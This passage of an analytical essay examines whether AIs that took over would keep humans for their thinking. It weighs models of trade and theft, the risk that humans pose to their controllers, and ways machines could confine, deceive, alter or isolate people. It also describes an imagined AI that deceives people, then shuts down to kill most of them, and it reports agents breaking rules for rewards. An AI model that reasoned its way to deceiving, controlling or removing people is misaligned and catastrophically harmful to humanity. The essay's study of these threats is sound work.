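This is the same retention condition, but measured in machines. Here b is 0.1 and k is 0.2, so she doesn't meet it. Comparing food with electricity gives a rough idea of the energy part of k, but k also includes land, materials and everything else she uses.

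The value of b also depends on how many people there are. Ten people could describe all 100 pictures, so an eleventh would have to write proofs, at one an hour, and her b would be only 0.01. Billions of people would be worth keeping only if the machines wanted an enormous amount of whatever work people were least bad at.

Ricardo's theorem guarantees that both sides can gain from trade, but not that the weaker side will gain enough to live on. In the example, the person could write one proof an hour by herself, and her descriptions save the machines the equivalent of ten. Any wage between one and ten proofs an hour would leave both sides better off than working separately. But she needs the equivalent of 20 proofs an hour to live, so she would starve even on the highest wage the machines had reason to offer.

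### Noah Smith's case for human jobs

The economist Noah Smith (2024) argues in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* that people could keep good jobs even if AI were better at every job. He imagines a venture capitalist who types faster than anyone else but still hires a secretary, because he can't do both jobs at once and an hour of making deals is worth more to him than an hour of typing.

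For AI, Smith thinks the corresponding limit is computing power, which human thinking doesn't require. In Smith's example, an AI using a given amount of computing power could produce $1,000 of value in an hour as a doctor, or $2,000 as an electrical engineer. A human doctor would produce $200 in the same hour. It is best for the AI to do the engineering and the human to see the patient, even though the AI is five times better at medicine. Smith doesn't think cheaper computing would change this. A richer society would find more valuable uses for AI, so diverting it from them would mean giving up more value.

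The example leaves out what the doctor eats, but Smith deals with this later. His argument requires a limit on AI that doesn't also apply to people, which rules out energy. If making more AI took only more energy, he accepts that it could make economic sense to starve people to get it. Markets have done similar things before, and he mentions the farms that take most of the Colorado River's water and the cash crops thought to have worsened a famine in nineteenth-century India.

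Smith is hopeful for two reasons. First, energy isn't the only thing that makes chips hard to produce. By a rule of thumb called Rock's law, the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years, while energy prices have changed little. Second, he thinks governments would step in before people starved. When he reposted the essay in 2026, he stressed that he had called plentiful work possible, not certain, and he supported legal limits on the land and energy that data centres use.

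Neither reason would last long after a takeover. No human government could limit the machines, and Smith says he assumes throughout that people own the AI. Chip factories would still be a bottleneck for a while, but self-sufficient machines could by definition build more of them. They could then turn land, energy and materials into machines, which is the case in the last row of the table.

### What a person's work would be worth

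If machines can make more machines, nobody needs to pay a person more than a machine would cost to do the same work. That cost has been falling quickly. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* reports that the price of a given level of AI performance has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, which is roughly a 13-fold drop each year. At that rate, a task that costs $20 to automate today would cost about $1.50 in a year.

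*Why I'm Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage* objects that comparative advantage does not predict wages, the number of jobs or who gets the gains. Barnett (2025) warns in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* that wages could fall too low to live on. Smith himself points to a model by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in which wages keep rising while a few tasks still require people, then collapse, though not to zero, when machines take over the last task.

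People fare better in other models. The podcast Justified Posteriors discusses work by the economist Pascual Restrepo, in which a person whose job AI can do earns the value of the computing power needed to replace them. Labour's share of total income falls towards zero, yet average wages are higher than before AI. But output in this model comes only from computing and human work, so machines never outbid people for farmland. People who kept their land could always ignore the machines and live as they did in 2025, but after a takeover they would keep it only if the machines let them.

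*Life after work* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) makes a similar assumption. It predicts that full automation would make most people richer even as wages collapse, because people would live on their investments. That may be a reasonable forecast if courts enforce property rights, but machines in control wouldn't have to pay dividends.

Over the past few centuries, cities, ships and telephones have put ordinary workers in competition with many millions of people who are better than they are at everything, yet ordinary workers have become much richer. This history also supports the view that human work will survive, but competition with machines differs in an important way. A genius needs about as much food as a labourer and takes just as long to raise, so nobody could use the resources that support a labourer to get a better worker instead. With machines, those same resources could build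 and run a better worker.

### Horses

Horses had a comparative advantage at pulling things, but cars still replaced them. Soares and Yudkowsky write on their book's website that the horse population fell by more than 80% from a peak around 1910 (*But we still have horses. Why wouldn't AI keep us around?*). The worldwide population has fallen much less, by about 40% since 1890. Smith explains that horses lost out because the city land for their stables and the human time spent caring for them had become more valuable for other purposes. Their feed had become cheaper. So upkeep can become unaffordable even if it takes no more resources than before, because someone finds a better use for those resources.

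The US horse population fell from around 20 million in 1912 to 4.5 million in 1959 and has since risen to 6.65 million, according to a reader of *Why comparative advantage does not help horses*, a forum post. But most of today's horses survive because people are fond of them, not because they are useful.

People are more adaptable than horses. A horse can't retrain, use a computer or save money, and engines took over nearly all the work horses did. Adaptability should help people as long as there are new jobs they can learn faster than machines can, but it won't help if machines also learn every new job.

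*Why comparative advantage does not help horses* makes the more basic objection that horses never traded with anyone. In Ricardo's example, England on its own needs 220 hours of work to make one unit each of cloth and wine, and Portugal needs 170. Each country agrees to specialise only if it does better than it would alone, so neither can lose. This assumes that each could refuse and be left in peace. If an English dictator conquered Portugal, he would still want the Portuguese to do whatever work they did best, but they might be worse off than before. People could not refuse after a takeover, just as horses could not.

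A conqueror may also want the land more than the labour. The post quotes Yudkowsky's example of the European settlement of the Americas. Europeans could have profited from peaceful trade with Native Americans, but the land was often worth more to them than anything its owners would have sold. The post adds that conquerors sometimes take both land and labour.

### The cost of supervision

The example so far leaves out that somebody has to explain the task to the person, wait for her answer and check it. A reader of the same post notes that this extra work could make the value of human work negative. He compares the machines to someone who is making dinner with $77 worth of ingredients and wouldn't accept a toddler's offer to take over at any price.

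Another critic of the jobs argument compared people to a moody seven-year-old. No office or high-tech factory would hire the child, and most would pay to keep him out. An opponent answered that this has more to do with law and custom than with economics. Eighteenth-century rural American families expected children as young as five to help on the farm, and a seven-year-old today could stock shelves. The critic replied that modern production is less forgiving. A child might be useful in a small sweet shop but would only get in the way at a jelly bean factory, and the critic expected a factory built by advanced AI to be even less forgiving.

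The critic is right about work tightly connected to other work. If a thousand fast processes are waiting for a person's answer, the delay could do more harm than the answer does good. But much mental work can wait. Machines could give a mathematician a problem, work on something else, and look at the result a month later. Checking a proof is also far easier than finding one. The objection about supervision is therefore strongest for managers and weakest for people who work alone on problems with checkable answers. However, those are also the problems on which AI is easiest to train.

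### People as a ready stock

Billions of trained adults would already be alive when machines took over. Pueyo (2018), in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*, counts this as a reason to use human workers at first. He imagines automated firms competing to grow, with almost no political limits. For simple jobs, he thinks these firms might choose between people and machines mainly by how much energy each uses. People are made of common elements that nature recycles, while machines need materials that are getting scarcer.

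Pueyo expects AI to replace people in the jobs that need the most thought, including running companies. His argument is a stronger case for keeping cleaners than mathematicians, so it only weakly supports keeping people for their thinking. But the point about existing stock applies to brains too. Living adults already exist, so at first the machines would compare their upkeep with the cost of building and running substitutes.

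How long this lasts depends partly on how fast AI labor grows relative to human labor. Epoch AI estimates that the AI chips shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million agents at once using frontier models, or billions using efficient open models. An agent can work 168 hours a week, so the frontier agents could work as many hours as 140 to 720 million people working 40 hours each. Roughly 3.5 billion people have jobs, which is 5 to 25 times as many. If the number of agents doubled every year, they would match the hours of human workers in two to five years.

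An hour of an agent's work isn't equal to an hour of a person's, and a takeover could disrupt chip production. Still, people's advantage in numbers looks likely to last years rather than decades for mental work. It should last longer for physical work, because robots are scarcer than chips.

The argument also applies only to people who are already alive, since someone has to feed and teach a child for about 20 years before she is much use. Machines that kept people for this reason alone might let the present generation work and prevent the next from being born.

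### Thompson's model of trade and theft

An AI that can take whatever it wants might still not take everything. Henry Thompson's *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (2026) uses models that economists developed to explain why kings and bandits often leave their victims something. The AI he describes cares nothing for human welfare and wants as many resources as it can get. In his example, it needs zinc, which people own and produce, and it can either buy the zinc or steal it at lower cost.

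In the simplest of Thompson's four cases, people are strong enough to punish theft. The AI trades if it expects them to punish it for stealing, and they will if they would lose less by punishing the theft than from the theft itself. People can't do this after a takeover, so the other three cases matter more here.

In the first case, several AIs each control a territory, and people can flee from one to another. The local AI can steal everything, or take a smaller share so that people stay. In the second case, one AI controls everyone, and people can't leave or punish it. But if it takes everything, they have neither the means nor a reason to produce much afterwards. The AI therefore has what the economist Mancur Olson called an *encompassing interest* in their output, and may prefer to tax them.

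Both cases lead to the same condition. Let S be what the AI gets in the first year by taking everything, s what it gets in each later year if it does so, and T what it gets every year by taking a moderate share. Let δ be the value it places on a unit of zinc next year compared with a unit today. Taking the moderate share for ever is worth T/(1 − δ), and taking everything is worth S + δs/(1 − δ). The moderate share is at least as good if

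δ ≥ (S − T) / (S − s)

Suppose S is 100, T is 60 and s is 20. The AI then holds back from stealing if δ is at least 0.5, meaning it values next year's zinc at least half as much as this year's. Thompson expects an AI to be much more patient than that, since it can back itself up and has most of its existence ahead of it. He warns that developers who try to make AI safer by giving it only short-term goals could make it more likely to steal.

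In the last case, the AI has only one chance to take anything, perhaps because its rivals will soon arrive. If people produce a large surplus, it will steal all of it. So they threaten to produce only enough to live on, which leaves almost nothing worth stealing. The AI can then ignore them or pay in advance for zinc they have yet to make. If bought zinc is worth 50 to the AI and ignoring people is worth 40, it will buy as long as it values zinc delivered later at 80% or more of its value now. Thompson takes this case from a study of traders who dealt with bandits in precolonial west central Africa.

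| People's position | If the AI is patient enough | If it isn't |
|---|---|---|
| They can flee to a rival AI | It takes a moderate share every year | It takes everything, and people flee |
| One AI has them trapped | It taxes them every year | It takes everything, then whatever little they still make |
| The AI has one chance to take | It pays in advance | It ignores them, and they produce just enough to live on |

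Thompson concludes that disaster requires people to be unable to punish the AI, unable to escape it, and unlucky enough to face an impatient one. He says the same logic also covers slavery, in which the AI would provide food, medicine and education only as far as they increased output.

### Does the AI want what people make?

Thompson's argument depends on s being small. If the AI robs people of everything, it gets little zinc in later years, because there is nobody else to produce it. He says in a footnote that the AI would want zinc from people because its own thinking is better spent on problems such as interstellar engineering. It should therefore leave mundane work to people, who have a comparative advantage at it. The footnote doesn't cover what else the AI could do with the resources people live on.

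Suppose the AI could seize everything and spend it all on machines that mine zinc in people's place. It would get nothing in the first year and, say, 70 in every year after that. This would be better for the AI than taxing people at 60 if δ is more than 6/7, or about 0.86. With these numbers, a very impatient AI robs people, a moderately patient one taxes them, and a very patient one replaces them. Patience protects people in Thompson's model only because he leaves out this option. If the machines could produce only 50, the AI would do better to keep taxing people however patient it was.

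The ability to flee has a similar weakness, because a rival AI would take refugees in only if they produced more than it could make with the land they needed. The threat to produce only enough to live on has this weakness too, since it works only if the AI leaves people their farms.

Thompson considers a self-sufficient AI that wants nothing people make. He thinks it would have little reason to steal, but it might still harm people as a side effect, for instance through pollution. He suggests that people could pay it to stop, but that would be difficult if they had nothing it wanted.

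### Forcing people to think

Mental work is harder to check than zinc, which might help people. An overseer can weigh zinc but can't easily tell whether a mathematician is stuck or pretending to be. In 1984, the economist Stefano Fenoaltea argued that slave owners relied on punishment for work that mostly took effort, such as cutting cane, and on rewards for work that took care, because frightened people do careful work badly. If he was right, an AI would have to reward people to get good thinking from them.

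AIs that took over might not have to offer people much in return for mental work. The Soviet Union ran prison laboratories in which captive scientists and engineers designed aircraft and other equipment. Andrei Tupolev led the design of the Tu-2 bomber while a prisoner. The inmates ate better than prisoners in ordinary camps and had some hope of release. So captors can get difficult mental work out of people, at least those who are used to doing it and can expect something better if they succeed.

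Machines could also detect slacking in ways a prison guard couldn't. They could give 20 isolated mathematicians the same problem and reward whoever solved it first. They might monitor brain activity. These methods work best when the answer is easy to check. If machines wanted people's judgement on questions that machines couldn't settle, such as whether all their copies shared a blind spot, they would have trouble telling honest advice from bad advice. That would give people more bargaining power but make their advice less valuable, because the machines couldn't rely on it.

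A strike can deprive the machines of no more than the value of the work. If b is greater than k, people could bargain over the difference by threatening to stop thinking. But if b is less than k, the machines would lose nothing from a strike, and it would give them another reason not to feed people.

### Competition between machines

People might also disappear from the machines' economy without anyone deciding to remove them. Pueyo argues that firms which keep more of their earnings grow faster and gradually replace the others. In simplified form, a firm keeps

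earnings = output − wages − payments to owners − wear on machinery − taxes

Competition pushes each cost down. Firms that pay people more than they contribute shrink relative to those that don't. Rich people aren't safe either, because a firm that pays nothing to human owners can grow faster than one that pays them. Pueyo compares people who live off automated firms to parasites. Natural parasites survive high death rates by reproducing very quickly, which people couldn't do.

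The strength of this competitive pressure depends on whether people slow the machines' growth or only use up a fixed amount of their output. Suppose that two machine systems start out equal and can each grow by 20% a year. One of them supports a fixed number of people, which takes 1% of its output in the first year. That share shrinks as the system grows, so it falls behind at first but is never more than 1% smaller than its rival. Competition might take centuries to eliminate such a system, or might never do so, unless a small lead were enough for the rival to seize everything.

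Suppose instead that the second system uses people to make decisions, and that waiting for them reduces its annual growth from 20% to 18%. Its size relative to its rival then halves about every 41 years, and after four centuries it is about one eight-hundredth as large. Competition therefore threatens people who do the machines' thinking much more than people whom the machines support for some other reason.

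If people contributed more than they consumed, however, the system that kept them would grow faster. Competition doesn't change the retention condition but makes it harder to ignore, since systems that keep people who consume more than they contribute become a smaller part of the economy, whatever they intended. Human-machine hybrids would face the same pressure to drop their biological part if it slowed them down, so people who hope to escape this pressure by merging with machines until there is no clear line between the two might not succeed.

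A single ruling AI would have no rivals to outgrow it, so it could wait before deciding whether people were useful. It could also keep them forever, even if they used more resources than they produced, if it had some other motive, such as affection. If it cared only about usefulness, it would replace them once it found something better. However, Thompson cites the economist Joshua Gans, who suggests that an AI may be unable to control the other AIs it creates to gather resources. If those AIs competed for energy and computing power, the ones that relied on people could be outcompeted even under a single ruler.

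## The incentive to remove unpredictable people

People could think well enough to earn their upkeep many times over and still be a bad bargain, if one of them might someday bring down the whole system. This danger is R in the retention condition, and many writers on AI risk think it would be reason enough for machines to get rid of people. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. An AI with lasting goals wants its plans to succeed reliably.
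2. People may resist it, sabotage its equipment or build a rival AI.
3. Removing people costs less than supervising them.
4. The AI therefore removes them.

An AI that reasoned this way would want extreme control, but it wouldn't have to be angry or afraid. It would treat people as a source of unreliability, as an engineer treats a part that sometimes fails.

Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that advanced AIs of any design would tend to behave in certain harmful ways unless something explicitly counteracted the tendency. His example is a chess-playing robot that, without special precautions, would resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and take resources without regard for anyone's safety. Bostrom developed the idea further in *Superintelligence*. *On visions of a good future for humanity*, a forum essay, applies the idea to threats, arguing that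 an AI can reach almost any goal more easily once it has eliminated them.

In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) compare this reasoning to the theory in international relations that states seek power mainly to survive. They think an AI's goals might or might not conflict with ours. They quote a 2023 review by Rose Hadshar, who found it hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none. In a survey from the same year, 40% of AI researchers saw at least a 50% chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043.

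Soares argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that people who have just built one superintelligence could build another, which might threaten the first even if people couldn't. He thinks killing everyone would be easier for the AI than either making all of its infrastructure strong enough to withstand whatever people built next or monitoring people who were trying to evade detection.

Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow, because none of them is about how useful people would be to the machines. We keep nuclear reactors, which need constant supervision, because we want the electricity. The argument also needs the premise that human thinking wouldn't be useful enough to the machines to justify the danger and the effort of guarding people.

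### Does every goal favour certainty?

An AI that wants as much of something as possible would trade some certainty for more of it. Suppose it wants paperclips and values two million exactly twice as much as one million. It should accept a 1% chance of losing everything in exchange for 2% more paperclips, since 0.99 × 1.02 is slightly more than 1. If people's thinking raised its expected output by more than the risk they posed lowered it, this AI would keep them.

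An AI with a modest goal could be more controlling. *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (Gans, 2018) recounts Bostrom's example of an AI that has to make exactly a million paperclips. The AI can never be certain that it has counted correctly, so it may keep using resources to find better ways to check. More paperclips would be worthless to it, and it could gain only a slightly higher chance of having succeeded, perhaps 99.999% instead of 99.99%. Unless people somehow helped it count, their creativity would have almost no value to such an AI, and even a tiny risk from them could be too much.

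Some goals give an AI no reason to seek output or control. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* gives the examples of an AI that aims to use as few resources as possible and one that aims to be as unintelligent as possible. An AI that cared only about the next ten years would also have little reason to worry about a rival that people might build fifty years from now.

Removing people can be risky too. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* points out that the classic arguments assume an AI could take over very easily and in many different ways. If it couldn't, its choice would be more complicated, because it might lose everything if an attempt failed. But waiting can also be dangerous. Rendall and colleagues note that people might fear an AI was about to gain the upper hand while the AI expected people to shut it down. Each side could then have a reason to strike first, even if both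 would rather cooperate.

So the first premise holds best for AIs that aim to make a fixed result as certain as possible, or that have so much to gain in the future that they would strongly avoid risking it. Such AIs would not be unusual, but other kinds are possible.

### What disarmed people could still do

People are most dangerous to an AI before and during a takeover, when they still run the power stations and command armies. Christiano, replying to Soares, agreed that killing most people might be the easiest way for a weak AI to win a conflict, but he thought the benefit would be negligible for a very powerful AI. He estimated that even a moderately advanced civilisation could reduce the chance of serious trouble from people to well below one in a billion using much less than a trillionth of its resources.

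The definition of takeover used here supports him to some extent, because it requires lasting control. A takeover would not really be lasting if people had a 10% chance each year of regaining control. Rendall and colleagues compare people trying to control a superintelligence to gorillas trying to control humans. They mean this as a warning, but it also implies that people would pose little threat to the machines after a takeover, just as gorillas pose too little threat for humans to exterminate them out of fear.

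Another reader of Soares's post suggested that machines could assign several superintelligent guards to each person. The guards could also run the person's housing and local equipment, and the reader thought they would use few resources compared with feeding the person. This is plausible if feeding a person takes about 4 kilowatts of electricity, as estimated earlier, since a guard that ran on 400 watts would add only about a tenth to that. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* also expects that AIs with a large enough advantage would need few resources to keep humanity alive and harmless. It adds that they would still need a reason to do so, such as caring about people at least slightly. Another reason could be that human thinking is useful to them.

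Building a rival AI takes computers and electricity, which the machines would control. At first they might only need to guard data centres and chip factories. But Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually make it possible to develop superintelligence on widely available hardware. The machines would then have to monitor or confiscate ordinary computers too. Without computers, even a skilled mathematician couldn't train a large neural network. The machines would also be much better than people at building AI, so a dangerous rival would be more likely to be built by them.

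Unpredictability is supposed to make people especially dangerous, and even a superintelligence probably couldn't predict them fully. Its computing power would be limited, and a society of billions of brains is far too complicated to model in every detail, so it would have to use approximations, which might work for years and then fail in an unusual case. People also change their behaviour according to what they think others, including the AI, expect of them. A saboteur would need to find only one weakness among all the cables and programs the AI had to defend.

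However, an AI could control people by limiting what they can do, without predicting what they will do. Zookeepers can't predict a tiger's movements from minute to minute, but they can build a fence that holds it wherever it goes. Even if human society is computationally irreducible, people with no weapons, computers or access to machinery would have few ways to surprise an AI.

People kept for their thinking are a harder case than tigers, because the machines would use what they produce. Disarming people removes most of the physical danger they pose, but they could still do harm through their work. An engineer could hide a flaw in a design, and an adviser could recommend a bad plan that sounded good. The machines could check a proof before using it, but they would have no such protection against bad advice on questions they couldn't settle themselves.

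### The machines' own control problem

A substitute for people might also turn against the AI that made it. Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, argues that a superintelligence might find other AIs as hard to control as we do. In his model, the stronger party can take everything the weaker one has. Anyone who switches on an AI has a control problem if the new AI has different interests, becomes more powerful than them, and wants more resources than they and everyone weaker hold in total.

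He assumes that an AI can improve itself only by switching on other AIs with more specialised goals, and that gaining power requires an AI that specialises in gaining power. To seize the world's resources, a paperclip-making AI would therefore have to switch on a power-seeking AI, which would become stronger than the paperclip AI and take its resources too. The paperclip AI can foresee this, so it would never switch the other AI on. It would stay weak and get its metal by trading with people.

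Gans considers two ways the paperclip AI might get around this problem. First, it might design its offspring's goals better than people could, for instance by telling it to hand over everything it seized. He replies that the offspring could never be sure it had completed its task, so it might keep gathering power instead of switching itself off. Second, the AI might improve itself without creating a separate AI. Gans says his paper cannot settle whether this is possible, and that if it is, the original danger returns.

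If Gans were entirely right, there would be no takeover. A takeover would therefore mean that at least one of his assumptions was false, or that some AI had made a mistake or been built to seek power from the start. But the AI in charge could still have trouble controlling the AIs it made later. In the retention condition, that trouble is R′, the substitute's risk. If R′ is large enough, the AI in charge might prefer human thinkers, who are slower, can't copy themselves and stay in one place.

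But Gans's own model doesn't support this hope. In it, an AI can safely switch on a *research* AI, one that looks for better ways to use resources, because a research AI has no power to seize anything. A research AI is also the substitute for a human scientist, so the model implies that R′ would be close to zero for the very work that people might otherwise do.

The model probably oversimplifies this, since an AI capable of original research could also learn how to gain power. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. Rendall and colleagues cite reports on the attack as evidence that AIs knowingly break rules to get rewards. An AI that does this could be dangerous to its makers even if nobody designed it to seek power.

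Still, machines could study a substitute in ways that they couldn't study a person. They could test a copy in thousands of simulated situations, look for dangerous plans in its internal workings, then erase it and start again. People do have one advantage, which is that machines could learn from thousands of years of history how prisoners, scientists and conquered peoples tend to act, but would have no such record for a newly designed mind. Machines might therefore prefer human help for a while, particularly in working out how to build safe successors, though people would have an obvious motive to mislead them.

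### The risk in numbers

An invented example shows how large the danger must be before it outweighs what people contribute. Suppose that the machines keep a million people, whose thinking adds 1% to the machines' output each year. Each person also has a 1 in 10 million chance each year of causing a total loss, in which the machines lose everything for good. If these chances are independent, the chance that at least one person succeeds in a given year is

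1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 9.5%

Even machines that cared only about the current year's output would remove these people, because keeping them would increase that output by 1% but carry a 9.5% chance of losing all of it.

If confinement made each person a thousand times less dangerous, the yearly risk would fall to about 0.01%. For machines that cared only about the current year, the gain from keeping people would then be a hundred times the expected loss, so they would keep them unless a substitute did better.

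But a total loss would cost the machines all later years as well. Let g be what people add each year, h the yearly chance of a total loss, and L the value of everything the machines would lose, with g and L both measured in years of output. Leaving upkeep aside, people are worth keeping only if

g > hL

Here g is 0.01, so the largest L at which people are still worth keeping is 0.01 divided by h.

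| Yearly risk from each person | Yearly risk from all million | Worth keeping if L is less than |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 9.5% | About 5 weeks of output |
| 1 in 10 billion | 0.01% | 100 years of output |
| 1 in 10 trillion | 0.00001% | 100,000 years of output |

Machines with a million years of steady output ahead of them would have to reduce the risk from the whole human population to less than 1 in 100 million a year. This is the strongest form of the control argument, because it requires only that the machines have a great deal to lose and that people add a little risk each year.

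The result changes if people's work has lasting effects. Suppose that one year of human thinking raises output by 1% permanently, as a discovery might. The gain is then 0.01L instead of 0.01, so L appears on both sides and cancels, leaving

0.01 > h

As long as the confined people keep making discoveries, they easily meet this condition, however long the machines expect to last. L also cancels for people who protect the machines from some other total loss, for example by serving as a backup or an outside adviser. A patient machine would therefore have little use for people who did routine mental work, and much more for people who made lasting discoveries or caught fatal mistakes.

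A new AI could still be worth more to the machines than the confined people, even if it adds less output. Suppose the machines must choose between them and L is 50. The people add 1% of a year's output, but a yearly risk of 0.01% means an expected loss of 0.5%, so their net value is 0.5%. The AI adds only 0.8%, but if its yearly risk is 0.001%, the expected loss is 0.05% and its net value is 0.75%.

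The machines could also keep fewer people. A thousand unconfined people, at the original 1 in 10 million each, would pose the same total risk as a million confined ones. If the best thousand produced most of the useful ideas, which seems likely for mathematics, the machines would have little reason to keep the rest, even if keeping some people were worth the risk.

### Failures that happen together

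Multiplying one person's risk by a million works only if each person's chance of rebelling successfully is independent of everyone else's. If people instead all succeed or all fail together, and each person's chance is still 1 in 10 million, then the chance that the whole population rebels successfully is also 1 in 10 million. But people who cooperate can do things that none of them could do alone, so each person's chance would probably be higher.

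Confinement can also fail for everyone at once. Suppose a software fault has a 0.1% chance each year of disabling all the guards for long enough to restore the original 9.5% danger. This adds 0.1% × 9.5%, or about 0.0095%, which nearly doubles the yearly risk of 0.01%. If the fault also damaged the rest of the machines' systems, people might have a 50% chance of winning, and the fault would add 0.05%, five times the ordinary risk. Confining each person more securely would not help much, because almost all the remaining danger would come from the rare year when all the guards failed together.

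The machines would also have trouble estimating such a risk. After a century without an incident, they still might not know whether the yearly risk was 0.01% or 0.1%. If they thought 0.01% and 1% were equally likely, they would have to plan for the average, about 0.5%, and nearly all of that would come from the chance that the higher figure was correct. To reduce the risk, they could run drills, build separate guard systems on different principles, and divide people among places that couldn't contact one another. However, drills can't test for problems that nobody has thought of.

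Replacing people with copies of one AI would also carry risks, because the copies are less independent of one another than people are. A flaw that makes one copy disobey may affect them all. Machines might keep some people just to avoid relying on a single kind of mind, but they could also use several different kinds of AI.

### Confinement

The machines could make people harmless without killing them, but each method would affect how well people could think. Confinement changes the brain least. A mathematician in a sealed town would keep her skills and could keep working on problems that don't require observing the outside world. The work of an economist or an inventor would soon suffer without such observation, and anyone's work gets worse without colleagues and new problems.

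Variety in how people think would shrink over time. If the machines had picked people for their independent points of view, raising the next generation in one place on one set of approved books would be a mistake. A reply to *Living with AGI*, A. Nobody's essay on human caretakers, proposes several separate groups with different amounts of freedom. The purpose of that proposal is to have more than one layer of backup. Separate groups would also preserve more kinds of thinking and make a general rebellion harder, though the machines would have more places to guard.

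Life in confinement could be anything from a comfortable university town to a cell, depending on which produced better work. Friendship and open discussion would probably help scientists think, but would also make it easier for them to conspire, so machines guarding against rebellion might isolate people even if the research suffered. People born in confinement might not miss life outside, but they would have no say over where they lived or what they worked on, and possibly none over whether they had children.

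### Persuasion

Guards might be unnecessary if people served willingly. Stock (2026), in *We're the best servants anyone could dream of!*, an extract from a book on AI and the human future, imagines a moderately intelligent AI that decides to deceive people instead of fighting them. It convinces them that it is serving them, while they build it more power stations, chips and memory, mine its rare earths, carry phones that record what they say and give it control of their weapons. Stock jokes that people already do all this. He adds that many of the brightest neglect their families to improve AI, and that they are also cheap.

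This is good evidence that the machines might not need force. It's weaker evidence that people would knowingly serve machines, because the engineers who work late today believe they are working for themselves, their employers or humanity. Much of the labour on Stock's list is also physical, such as mining, which the AI he imagines leaves to people because it is too messy for robots, not because people have special insight into it.

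People persuaded to cooperate could keep most of what makes them productive, since they would still have colleagues, ambitions and a world to investigate. *What would power-seeking misaligned AGI actually do?* describes *mutualism*, in which each side provides something the other values, and says it often arises between groups that pose no threat to each other. If the machines paid people well for work they enjoyed, both sides might gain, and the machines would need to tell fewer lies.

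The lies would be most harmful to people's judgement. A deceived population could still produce good theorems, but it would be much less useful for spotting mistakes in the machines' plans. If the machines had spent decades shaping what people read and believed, people might have absorbed the same mistakes. Their errors would then no longer be independent of the machines' own, so a second opinion from them would add little.

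This might be the most pleasant arrangement for the people involved. They could have families, careers and considerable freedom, and many would never discover that machines were in charge. Whether such a life is good depends partly on how much that deception matters. They would also be safe only as long as they were useful to the machines.

Stock, who doesn't expect doomsday, describes how it might happen. The AI would wait a century while people came to depend on it for power, water, transport and companionship, then switch itself off everywhere without warning. He thinks 95% of people would be dead within months. Years later, the AI would start up again and hunt down the survivors. An AI obsessed with certainty might not like this plan, since it couldn't defend itself for several years against anyone who found its hardware. But the plan shows that machines could use people now and still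 be able to remove them later. By the time the plan was possible, people would be so dependent that they would hardly be a threat, and the AI would have robots that could do everything people do.

### Changing what people want

The machines might try to make people obedient by altering their brains with drugs, implants, genetic engineering or some method nobody has thought of. If this worked perfectly, a person would keep her intelligence but lose any wish to resist. R would fall without confinement or deception, and the machines could allow her more freedom.

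It is doubtful that anyone could remove a person's defiance without also impairing her thinking. In 1985, the neurologists Paul Eslinger and Antonio Damasio described a man who had lost part of his frontal lobes in an operation to remove a tumour. He still did very well on intelligence tests, but he made disastrous decisions about work and money, and could spend hours choosing a restaurant. His case suggests that good judgement depends on caring about outcomes as well as reasoning about them. Scientists also need to be dissatisfied with an explanation before they look for a better one, and they sometimes have to defy people they respect. A treatment that made a scientist incapable of defying the machines might also stop her from telling them they were wrong.

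Advanced machines might eventually be able to alter a person more precisely, so that they stayed curious and argumentative about everything except who should rule. But machines that understood motivation and judgement well enough to separate them would know a great deal about how human thinking works, and would probably be close to building a substitute with the same abilities.

The reply to *Living with AGI* raises a related objection to making people content, which is that a simulation of happy people might do just as well if real people no longer strive or think independently. The objection isn't decisive, because contented people could still answer questions, but a population with no wish to change anything would be unlikely to have many new ideas.

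People changed in this way might sincerely say they were happy, but others would regard the change as a kind of death. In the discussion of *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares said that an AI that cared slightly about something like humans might produce an "optimized" version of them, and that he wouldn't count this as letting people live. A milder treatment would be harder to judge, because the original person would presumably have refused it, while the person who woke up afterwards might be glad.

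### Isolated brains and tissue

An isolated brain can't pick up a tool, talk secretly to others or leave. The machines would control everything it sensed and read only the signals they chose. It could still give misleading answers, but it would have almost no other way to do harm.

A brain might not think well without a body. In the early 1950s, psychologists at McGill University paid students to lie on a bed wearing translucent goggles and cardboard cuffs that limited what they could see and feel. Most quit within a few days. They found it hard to concentrate, and many began to hallucinate. These students still had working bodies, so an isolated brain with no input at all would probably do worse. To keep its judgement intact, the machines would have to give it a convincing simulated life with other people in it. They could then choose all of its experiences, which would make its opinions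 even less independent than those of a deceived population.

A brain in this position would be more helpless than a prisoner. If the simulation were pleasant, its life might be as good as ours, and it might never know it was in a simulation. If the machines found that fear or pain produced better answers, it could not hide, make itself unconscious or kill itself. Nobody outside would hear it complain unless the machines decided to record the complaint. They could keep it working for as long as its neurons survived.

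Cultured neural tissue reduces the risk most, because a dish of neurons has no plans to carry out. It also has no education, opinions or experience of the world, so it has no judgement for the machines to preserve. Tissue that can only play simple games is safe because it lacks human judgement, but this also means it can't replace a human adviser. If the machines grew it into something with that judgement, it might have its own aims and refuse to cooperate.
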